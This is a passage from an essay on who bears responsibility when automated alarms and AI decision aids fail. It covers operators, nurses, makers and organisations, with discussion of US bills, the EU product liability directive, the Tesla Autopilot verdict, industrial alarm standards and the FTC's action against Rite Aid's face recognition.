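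The immunity would cover negligence, though a developer would remain liable for recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. Suppose a maker tests a diagnostic program carelessly and misses a fault, and a doctor follows a wrong recommendation that any competent doctor would have followed. Because the doctor was not negligent and the maker is immune, the patient would have to find a claim against the hospital or go without compensation. The Act also fits some alarms better than others. It probably would not have protected Omnilert at Kenwood, because the students were not clients who had engaged the principal for professional advice.

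Congress has shown little interest in the RISE Act. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. In June 2026, PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* showed the bill still in the Senate Commerce Committee. It was to take effect on 1 December 2025 and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since proposed the CLAIM Act, which would instead make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

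### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues that the human operator nearest to a failure can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame despite having had limited control. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline.

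An alarm misled the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. The nose was then so high that the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

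Elish also explains how certification can shift blame towards the operator. Under the official standard, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does that and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only component that can have failed. Omnilert used the same reasoning to defend its system at Kenwood, saying it had worked as designed.

Defenders of the final-decision view can reply that it doesn't require the operator to be the only one who answers. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since machines can't be, but she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'. She also says that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, although the system's design made it hard for them to use it. A defender can therefore blame the pilots for something while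 also blaming Airbus.

The blame does not always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. Patients sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that this happened partly because investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became widely known. Her cases show that crumple zones exist, but she chose them to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the problem is. She also studied public perceptions of blame, not court judgments.

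Still, legal outcomes sometimes follow the pattern Elish describes. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver did neglect the job of watching a machine that almost always drove itself, but Elish cites decades of research which found that people do this badly.

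### Duty without authority

The pilot's rule pairs responsibility with authority, but many nurses have responsibility without much authority. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report, describes a sepsis alert about a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse in Sacramento. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not allowed for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol whenever the system flagged a patient, and she needed a doctor's approval to override it.

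If a nurse in that position follows a false alert and the patient comes to harm, she has failed in her duty to use her own judgement. If she overrides the alert, she has broken a hospital rule and may face discipline if she turns out to be wrong. She also may not be able to make a good argument to the doctor. Patricia Ball Dunlap, a nursing researcher at the University of Minnesota, points out that a nurse who can't see why an algorithm flagged a patient will find it harder to meet her professional obligation to advocate for that patient.

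It is hard to tell how many nurses work under such rules. American Nurse reports that in a union survey of 2,300 nurses, 69% of those working where AI heavily directs care said it routinely contradicted what they knew to be right, and most could not override it. The union has a stake in the dispute, and the figure covers only some of the respondents. By contrast, Hart's hospital told Scientific American that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement, and Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, said decisions remain with care teams.

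Kaiser's statement may well be accurate, because requiring nurses to check every alert is different from requiring them to act on it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser, is required to check. He estimates that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet staff must leave other very sick patients to evaluate each one. Nurses under this rule can still use their own judgement about how to respond, whereas Beebe's hospital took away some of that judgement.

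Hospitals have some good reasons for rules like the one Beebe faced. Sepsis can kill quickly, nurses also make mistakes, and asking a doctor to confirm an override is a simple way to catch some of those mistakes. Hart and Beebe are also a selective sample, since nurses who wrongly overrode an alert are less likely to tell a reporter. But a hospital that takes the decision away from the nurse, even for good reasons, should not treat the nurse as the person who made it.

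People who hold the final-decision view can accept this and keep their view. Beck and colleagues argue that it is acceptable to hold the human in the loop responsible only if the designers of the shared decision have made that fair, and that it is not fair if the person doesn't understand how the machine reached its suggestion. Wiliński and Ranisch similarly require the person to have expertise and a suitable professional role, and warn that medical staff could otherwise become scapegoats. Even the RISE Act defines a learned professional as someone who exercises independent judgement, so a maker might lose its immunity if the hospital did not let nurses override the alarm.

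On this narrower version, accountability depends on who actually had the power to refuse. A doctor who can examine the patient and cancel the treatment has that power. Hart had it only in part, because he might have lost his job for refusing if the doctor had not overheard. If a nurse must give fluids whenever the alarm sounds, whoever wrote the protocol makes the final decision.

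## The view that the maker of the system answers

A hospital may set the protocol a nurse follows after an alarm, but the company that made the alarm largely determined when it would sound. The maker chose the training data, the default threshold and what appears on the nurse's screen, and it should have measured the error rates before selling the system. On this view the maker should pay when the system fails and someone is hurt, much as a car maker pays for faulty brakes, even if a more alert operator would have prevented the injury.

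### What the maker knows and can change

The maker of an alarm can collect results from all its customers, while an operator sees a few alarms at a time. Melissa Beebe, the nurse who doubted a sepsis alert about a patient with leukaemia, could at best win an argument about that patient. The maker could compare error rates across thousands of patients with leukaemia and, if the algorithm performed poorly for them, correct it in every hospital with one update.

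The maker can also foresee that operators will trust a system too much and stop watching it closely. The recitals (explanatory introduction) to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treat a user's "lack of concentration" as foreseeable behaviour that a court should consider when deciding whether a product was safe.

A company can insure itself against claims and add the premiums to the system's price, so all its buyers share the cost of failures. A nurse or an injured patient can't spread the cost this way. The same recitals overstate the case when they call liability without fault the "sole means" of dividing the risks of modern technology fairly, since the law itself lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover damages from anyone.

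### How product liability works

Unlike a negligence claim, a strict product liability claim depends on the product and not on how anybody behaved, so a careful maker can still lose. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If a patient dies of sepsis after an alarm stays silent, for example, the claimant has to prove that a defect in the alarm caused the death.

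The family would probably find the defect hardest to prove. American claims usually allege that one unit departed from its design, that the design itself was unsafe, or that the warnings were inadequate. The first kind of claim rarely applies to software, because every copy is the same. Florida's courts use two tests for unsafe designs. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, explains them in a brief to an appeal court, *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must point to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger.

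Every detector makes mistakes, so one missed patient does not prove a defect under either test. If the family argue only that the threshold should have been lower, the maker can reply that this would have produced more false alarms. The family have a better case if a feasible sensor or classifier would have had a larger d′, and so made fewer errors of both kinds, or if a better display would have helped with little drawback. At Kenwood, for example, putting the cancellation on top of the original picture would not have made the software miss any guns.

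The family must also show that the nurse would have responded to an alarm and that the treatment would have worked. The maker could point out that the nurse had been ignoring most alarms that week, which might help its defense even if the system's false alarms were the reason.

The maker may then argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect when the product went on sale, that the customer altered the product, or that the user misused it. A court may also reduce the award if the injured person was careless.

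### Directive 2024/2853

The EU is about to extend these rules expressly to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), corrected in May 2026, applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to cover older products, so most alarms now in use will stay under the old rules. An update that substantially changes an old system would probably bring it under the new rules, because the recitals treat such a system as entering the market again.

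Each member country has to pass its own law to put the Directive into effect, and not all are ready. Five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a new law passes, injured people there will probably have to rely on the old law.

Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must consider any failure to do so. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example, and a sepsis alarm is similar.

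Injured people rarely have the evidence they need. The Directive lets a court order the maker to disclose the evidence it holds, with protection for trade secrets, once the claimant has made a plausible case. The recitals extend this to documents that the maker would have to create by compiling its data, so a family might obtain the alarm's miss rate for patients like their relative. The Directive also lets courts presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove.

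| What has been established | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
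| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. The last one matters most for machine learning, because the claimant can persuade the court that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. But the claimant still has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. A family who know only that the alarm stayed silent have not shown a defect, since even an alarm that catches 90% of sepsis cases misses one in ten.

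Under the Directive, a maker's liability to the patient does not shrink because a nurse also made a mistake, which is almost the reverse of how the RISE Act treats operators. The maker can owe the full amount and then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. A clause in the sales contract can't limit what the maker owes the patient.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. If European police handcuffed four boys because of a false gun alert, the boys would need an injury or a recognised psychological condition to sue the maker under the Directive.

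This gives makers a reason to set thresholds too low, because a missed case is much more likely than a false alarm to lead to a lawsuit. In the screening programme with 100 real sepsis cases among 100,000 patients, lowering the threshold to catch 99% of cases instead of 90% would prevent nine misses. It would also add about 22,000 false alarms, which would take staff more than 1,800 hours to check at five minutes each. The maker would avoid up to nine claims, while the hospital's staff would do the extra work. Hospitals might refuse to buy such an alarm, but only if they knew its error rates.

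#### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed another law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the makers of high-risk AI systems, and the organisations that deploy them, to disclose evidence about those systems. Courts could also have presumed that a defendant's breach of a duty of care influenced the system's output, if the claimant proved the breach and it probably had that effect. The proposal could also have helped with harms that the product rules leave out, such as discrimination, where national law compensates them.

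The proposed EU AI Liability Directive would have done little for someone harmed by a person who acted on an alarm. One of its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a human decision then caused the damage, on the ground that ordinary law can already trace such harm to the human.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But that Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI, and an injured person still needs another law to claim compensation.

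### The AI LEAD Act

American product liability is mostly state law, but in September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would add a federal right to sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* explains that the bill classifies AI systems as products. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill defines these systems to include software that makes or facilitates "predictions, recommendations, actions, or decisions", so it would cover most alarms that use machine learning.

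The National Law Review lists four possible claims against developers: defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. Deploying organisations could be liable if they misused a system or modified it without permission. Otherwise, they could ask the court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent. A hospital that used an alarm as directed could therefore leave the maker to defend the claim alone. PolicyRisk adds that courts could infer a defect in some incidents but would not have to. This rule is weaker than the EU's presumptions.

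Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as co-sponsors in March 2026, but PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* still showed the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee that June. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list it among enacted laws in early August. Like the RISE Act, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for a fatal crash between a driver and Tesla, which made his car and its driver-assistance system, Autopilot. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the facts, most of which both sides accepted.

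On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but did not sound an alarm or brake. It drove through the junction and hit the Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

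McGee knew he was responsible for watching the road. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, and the two sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash. The car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. One of the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee's phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot.

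But Tesla also had reason to expect trouble. Its manual warned owners to use Autopilot's steering only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let them switch it on elsewhere. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

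Stempel (2025) reports for Reuters that Judge Beth Bloom let a jury decide because she found enough evidence that Autopilot's defects were a "substantial factor" in the injuries, and because McGee's admissions did not automatically make him solely responsible. She dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but kept those about design and warnings. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. Benavides Leon had not accepted the risk of misusing Autopilot, as Tesla could argue McGee had.

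The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, out of a total of about $129 million. The jury attributed the rest to McGee, who was not a defendant. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Under the EU's new rules, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation for a defective product, because a driver's mistake does not reduce what a maker owes a bystander.

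Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The Chamber of Commerce, supporting Tesla, argues that no 2019 car could have prevented the consequences of McGee's recklessness. The plaintiffs had pointed to three missing features: a geographical limit on Autopilot, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber says none was standard in the industry at the time, and that the braking feature would have made cars stop for things that were not there. It also argues that makers need not warn of obvious dangers, and that large awards will discourage them from adding safety technology.

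The point about braking is fair, since it describes the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. It does not apply to the geographical limit, which would have enforced a restriction already in Tesla's manual. The fear about innovation is harder to assess, because a maker that has to pay for crashes might drop a useful feature or might sell it with better safeguards.

Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

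### The shooting at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville. He killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and injured others before killing himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software, the product that later raised the false alarm at Kenwood, was installed at the school but raised no alarm before the shooting.

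Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman shot in the arm, sued on 1 May 2026. NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* names the defendants as Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed the software. The suit alleges that the system had known limits related to camera placement and lighting, according to NDTV. WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting* reports that Henin's lawyer told a local radio station that Omnilert changed its marketing after the shooting.

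Omnilert denies that its software malfunctioned. It told WPLN News that the school district had chosen to run the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria. It said this camera was pointing at a different part of the room. The same camera later detected police officers' drawn guns, which suggests that the software was working. The district gave a slightly different explanation, saying that the gunman was too far from the cameras.

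If Omnilert's account is right, the system missed the gun because of gaps in camera coverage, not because it was defective. Omnilert also believes that the gunman kept the weapon hidden until he began shooting, in which case even a perfect camera system could not have warned Henin before the first shot. Henin would then have to show that Omnilert or the installer gave bad advice about the cameras, or led the district to expect more than the system could do.

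Escalante's parents sued the school district and the Nashville government instead. According to Nashville Scene, their complaint cites the gunman's history of violence as well as the failure to detect his weapon. The two lawsuits name different defendants over the same failure to detect the gun. The contract, the installation plans and Omnilert's sales material could help show who chose the cameras and on what advice.

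### Makers that accept liability

Some makers have accepted responsibility without a court ruling. Digital Diagnostics sells LumineticsCore, which examines images of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a condition that can cause blindness. According to the company, LumineticsCore became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor's oversight, in 2018. Staff with minimal training can run the test in a general clinic, and no specialist checks the result.

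The company states in its brochure that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". This fits both the final-decision view and the maker's view, because the software makes the diagnosis and no professional reviews it. The promise is also a selling point, since family doctors might otherwise hesitate to use a test they are not qualified to check.

The brochure describes the promise as unique, so it is not evidence that other makers will do the same. The promise covers the algorithm's performance, but probably not a clinic's mistakes, such as photographing the eye badly or forgetting to refer a patient who tested positive. A maker of sepsis alarms would be taking a larger risk with such a promise, because the outcome depends on how quickly each hospital responds.

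### Changed thresholds, warnings and professionals

Makers often reply that the customer changed the settings. Under the Directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and then puts it into use counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a classifier for a purpose the maker never considered might well meet that test. A hospital that moved the threshold within a range the maker offered probably would not, because the maker should have foreseen that change when it assessed the risks.

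Even then, the change can matter to causation. Suppose the hospital raises the sepsis alarm's threshold, and misses in the screening programme rise from 10 to 27 as a result. The new setting accounts for 17 of those misses, and a record of each patient's score would show which ones. The alarm would have sounded at the maker's default threshold for patients who scored above it but below the hospital's, while the change made no difference for patients who scored below both. Makers therefore have a good reason to keep such records. Under the Directive's recitals, courts should also presume that a product was defective if it can't log its operation as the law requires.

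Warnings are a weaker defence in Europe. The recitals state that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and that a maker can't escape liability by listing every conceivable side effect. American law gives warnings more weight, but Judge Bloom let the jury consider Tesla's warnings partly because owners might have had difficulty finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen. A useful warning gives operators information they can act on. A nurse can do more with "about one alarm in 57 will be true on this ward" than with "this system may produce false alarms". The maker needs the hospital's base rate to work out that figure, so the maker and the hospital have to produce the warning together.

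The most serious objection to this view is that a skilled professional is also involved. In most American states, a maker of prescription drugs can meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient, a rule called the learned intermediary doctrine. Courts also apply it to many medical devices. The rule makes sense when the doctor has the time and information to judge the risk, but it generally does not excuse a defective design.

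A professional can review an alarm only if it sounds. When a screening system stays silent, the nurse may never look at the patient, because the hospital bought the system so that nurses would not have to examine everyone. The maker can hardly defend itself by pointing to professional judgement when its product gave nobody a reason to exercise it. The maker has a better argument when the operator was supposed to be watching anyway, as McGee was, which may be partly why the jury gave him about two-thirds of the blame.

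The maker's position is strongest when the alarm was right and somebody dismissed it. When the nurse silenced a true sepsis alarm while reviving another patient, the family of the patient with sepsis, who died, could argue that the system was defective because it had given many false alarms that night. The maker would reply that its alarm had detected the sepsis, and that the hospital had put too few nurses on the ward.

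## The view that the organisation answers, even when no individual is at fault

A hospital decides how many nurses work each night, what else they have to do, whom they can call for help and how much training they get before an alarm system goes live. Nurses control none of this, and the system's maker controls only part of the training. On the organisational view, the hospital should therefore answer for harm that follows from an alarm, even when nobody on its staff deserves blame.

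Suppose the nurse who silenced a true sepsis alarm while reviving another patient was working under three earlier decisions. A finance manager had approved one nurse for thirty patients because that was normal at night, a technician had kept the maker's default alarm threshold, and a committee had required nurses to check every alarm. Each decision was defensible by itself, but together they required more work than one nurse could do. The nurse had already answered fifty false alarms that night, which at five minutes each is more than four hours of work. None of these people had added up that time. The hospital could have done so, because it held the staffing rota, the alarm records and the rule, while each employee saw only one of them.

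Another argument is that the hospital benefits from the alarm, by treating sepsis earlier or needing fewer staff to watch patients, so it seems fair that it should bear the costs too. Like the maker, it can insure against claims, and an insurer may ask about staffing and alarm rates before setting a premium. The argument is weaker for a state school or a charity hospital, which makes no profit and may pay damages out of the budget that also pays teachers or nurses.

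### Two ways to hold an employer liable

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a legal wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful in hiring, training and supervising that employee. But the injured person must first prove the employee's wrong, which is usually negligence. A hospital would probably be vicariously liable if a nurse silenced an alarm to finish a private phone call, but not if the nurse did so to save another patient's life, because the nurse was then probably not negligent. Vicarious liability therefore does not help a victim when every employee was careful. It also generally excludes independent contractors, which matters in the United States because many doctors who work in hospitals are not hospital employees.

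In an organisational negligence case, a patient's family can claim that the hospital breached a duty of its own, without having to show that a particular nurse was careless. A leading American case is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). An 18-year-old broke his leg, a doctor put on a cast that cut off the circulation, and surgeons later amputated the leg below the knee. The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a verdict against the hospital, holding that the jury could fault it for having too few trained nurses to recognise and report the problem, and for failing to require a consultation with another doctor.

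The sepsis patient's family would make similar complaints about staffing and escalation. They would have to show that a reasonable hospital would have put more nurses on the ward or raised the threshold, and that this would probably have saved the patient. The hospital might reply that its staffing was normal. Courts give weight to normal practice but don't have to accept it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but a federal appeals court still held the owners liable.

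### Milford Haven and the limits on alarm rates

Industrial plants have the longest experience of treating alarms as a management problem. On 24 July 1994 an explosion wrecked part of the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, after a lightning strike disturbed the plant. A valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, according to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The operators' screens gave them no overview of what was happening. Alarms had been pouring in for five hours, according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* *Intelligent alarming* (Hollender and Beuthel, 2007), published in the journal of the engineering company ABB, reports that the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds.

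The HSE found that the excessive number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective. It also found poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had assessed for safety, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators may have had some part in that last failing, but the HSE took the companies to court. Process Engineering's *Lightning strike leads to fines* (2000) reports that Texaco and Gulf Oil, which jointly owned and ran the refinery, pleaded guilty to four charges and paid fines of almost £200,000. The explosion caused 26 injuries, and the fires burned for two days.

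In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009 and the international standard IEC 62682 in 2014. All three have since been revised, most recently EEMUA 191, whose fourth edition came out in December 2024, according to Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024). IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out the main limits for large plants with a central control room.

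| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console | About 1 every ten minutes | More than 2 every ten minutes |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms left active for a long time, such as 24 hours | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. Only about 5% of alarms should have the highest priority, because the label is useless to operators if too many alarms have it. The target average of one alarm every ten minutes is based on an estimate of how long a person needs to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant respond. At Milford Haven, each operator received about 125 alarms every ten minutes, more than twelve times the level that now counts as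 a flood.

Publications differ on the upper limit. The magazine Chemical Engineering says an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour over the long term, while *Alarm management by numbers*, published by Emerson, which sells control systems, puts the point for action at 18. Many plants far exceeded both. Hollender and Beuthel wrote in 2007 that more than 2,000 alarms a day per operator was typical, an average of about 14 every ten minutes, which amounts to a permanent flood. But *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), an industry consortium's study of 37 consoles, found that about a third met the target of one every ten minutes in normal operation, and about another quarter had between one and two. The consortium existed to work on such problems, so its plants may have been better than most. Still, a company with a much worse record can't easily claim that the target is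 unrealistic.

Hollender and Beuthel conclude from EEMUA 191 that if management has failed to bring alarm rates down to a reasonable level, the operator "cannot be held accountable" for overlooking an important alarm. ABB sells alarm-management software, and an industry guide does not bind a court. But the principle has some official support in Britain. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, the HSE tells inspectors to treat the British version of IEC 62682 as "relevant good practice" at hazardous sites. When a company relies on an alarm to help prevent a major accident, the HSE counts the operator's response as part of the safety function, which brings extra requirements for training, testing and documentation. If the company wants credit for cutting the risk more than tenfold this way, it must meet the stricter standard for automatic safety systems. A company that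 relies on a person's check in its safety case must also make sure that person has time to do it.

The numbers don't transfer to a hospital ward. If the nurse's fifty false alarms came over six hours, that is about 1.4 every ten minutes, which an operator at a console could manage but a nurse who has to walk to thirty beds can't. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to recalibrate the limits. A hospital could start with how long a check takes and how much time a nurse can spare. If a check takes five minutes and a nurse can spare an hour per shift, the limit would be twelve alarms per shift.

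Another weakness is that the rate limits count true and false alarms alike. A plant could meet the target with one false alarm every ten minutes, all day. Under the HSE's principles, every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response, which partly deals with this problem.

### Rite Aid's face-recognition alerts

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. According to the complaint, the software compared shoppers with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, often from poor photographs, and sent employees a phone alert when it found a match. Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant employees should approach the shopper, ask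 them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

Rite Aid's first supplier had disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid still never asked whether anyone had tested the system's accuracy, and that its staff training barely mentioned false matches, if at all.

In one five-day period the software sent more than 900 alerts to over 130 shops, from New York to Seattle, all for the same photograph. Another photograph, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts in the next few months, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. Of those 1,000, 99% were around Los Angeles. An employee there who received two or three of them had little reason to suspect the photograph. Someone at head office could have found the problem by sorting the alerts by photograph, but the FTC alleges that Rite Aid didn't track false matches or keep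 accurate records of what happened after an alert. A later version of the software let employees report a "bad match". The FTC alleges that the company told employees to do this but didn't make sure that they did.

Rite Aid employees followed shoppers, searched them and accused them of theft in front of relatives. CBS News, citing the complaint, reports that one employee searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. The instruction "Approach and Identify" did not call for a search or a public accusation, so some employees may deserve blame. But they could not have known how often the alerts were wrong, because their employer had never found out. The FTC sued two Rite Aid companies and no employees.

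The company settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement quoted by The Record, it said it had used the technology in a "small group of stores" and had stopped before the FTC began investigating. The FTC puts the number of shops in the hundreds. A federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 23 February 2024. It bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. To use any other automated biometric surveillance, such as voice recognition, the company must:

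- name a qualified employee who is responsible for monitoring the system
- test the system before use and at least once a year, in conditions like those in the shops
- record, for each alert, any finding that it was wrong and what staff did because of it
- train operators every year, including on automation bias
- review the watchlist every month and remove any sample behind two or more false matches.

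The last rule would probably have removed the Bronx photograph from the list within weeks. The order also allows for individual accountability, because Rite Aid must review what its operators do and stop any who make the system riskier for customers from using it.

The FTC's announcement mentions no compensation for the shoppers. Rite Aid was already bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last shops in October 2025, less than two years into the ban. A practical weakness of relying on organisations is that they can run out of money or cease to exist before their victims get anything.

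### The responsibility gap

The companies at Milford Haven had failed to do things they could have done, and so had Rite Aid, if the FTC was right. A harder case is one in which the organisation was careful as well. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machine learning would make such cases common. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
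2. With an ordinary machine, the manual tells the operator how it will behave. Control passes from the maker to the operator, and responsibility passes with it. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the user is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is.
3. A learning machine can change its behaviour after it leaves the maker. If it uses a neural network, nobody can read off what it has learned. The maker can't predict what it will do, and neither can the operator.
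4. So for some of the machine's actions, nobody has enough control for it to be fair to hold them responsible.

Matthias thought that society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face this gap. In one of his examples, which resembles an alarm, a program looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies. Its designers have set it to avoid misses, even though this produces more false positives, and it tells a healthy patient that they have cancer. Matthias thought the programmer couldn't justly be blamed, because they had done the best that was possible and made the program's limits clear. Having a senior pathologist check each result is no solution, because the program is meant for places that don't have one.

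In a related argument about weapons, the philosopher Robert Sparrow asks in *Killer Robots* (2007) who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The designers built it to make its own decisions, the commander could not control those decisions, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Blaming the commander anyway would sometimes mean holding them "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control" (quoted in Danaher 2017, *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*). Sparrow thinks somebody has to be answerable for killing in war, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

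Some replies to Sparrow accept there is a problem and look to the organisation to solve it. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command already divides responsibility among people at different levels. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. A hospital's chief executive could sign something similar before an alarm is first used, and the family would then know whom to ask for an explanation. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't give anyone control, so it is less clear that the executive would deserve blame for an error nobody could have prevented.

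### The sceptics
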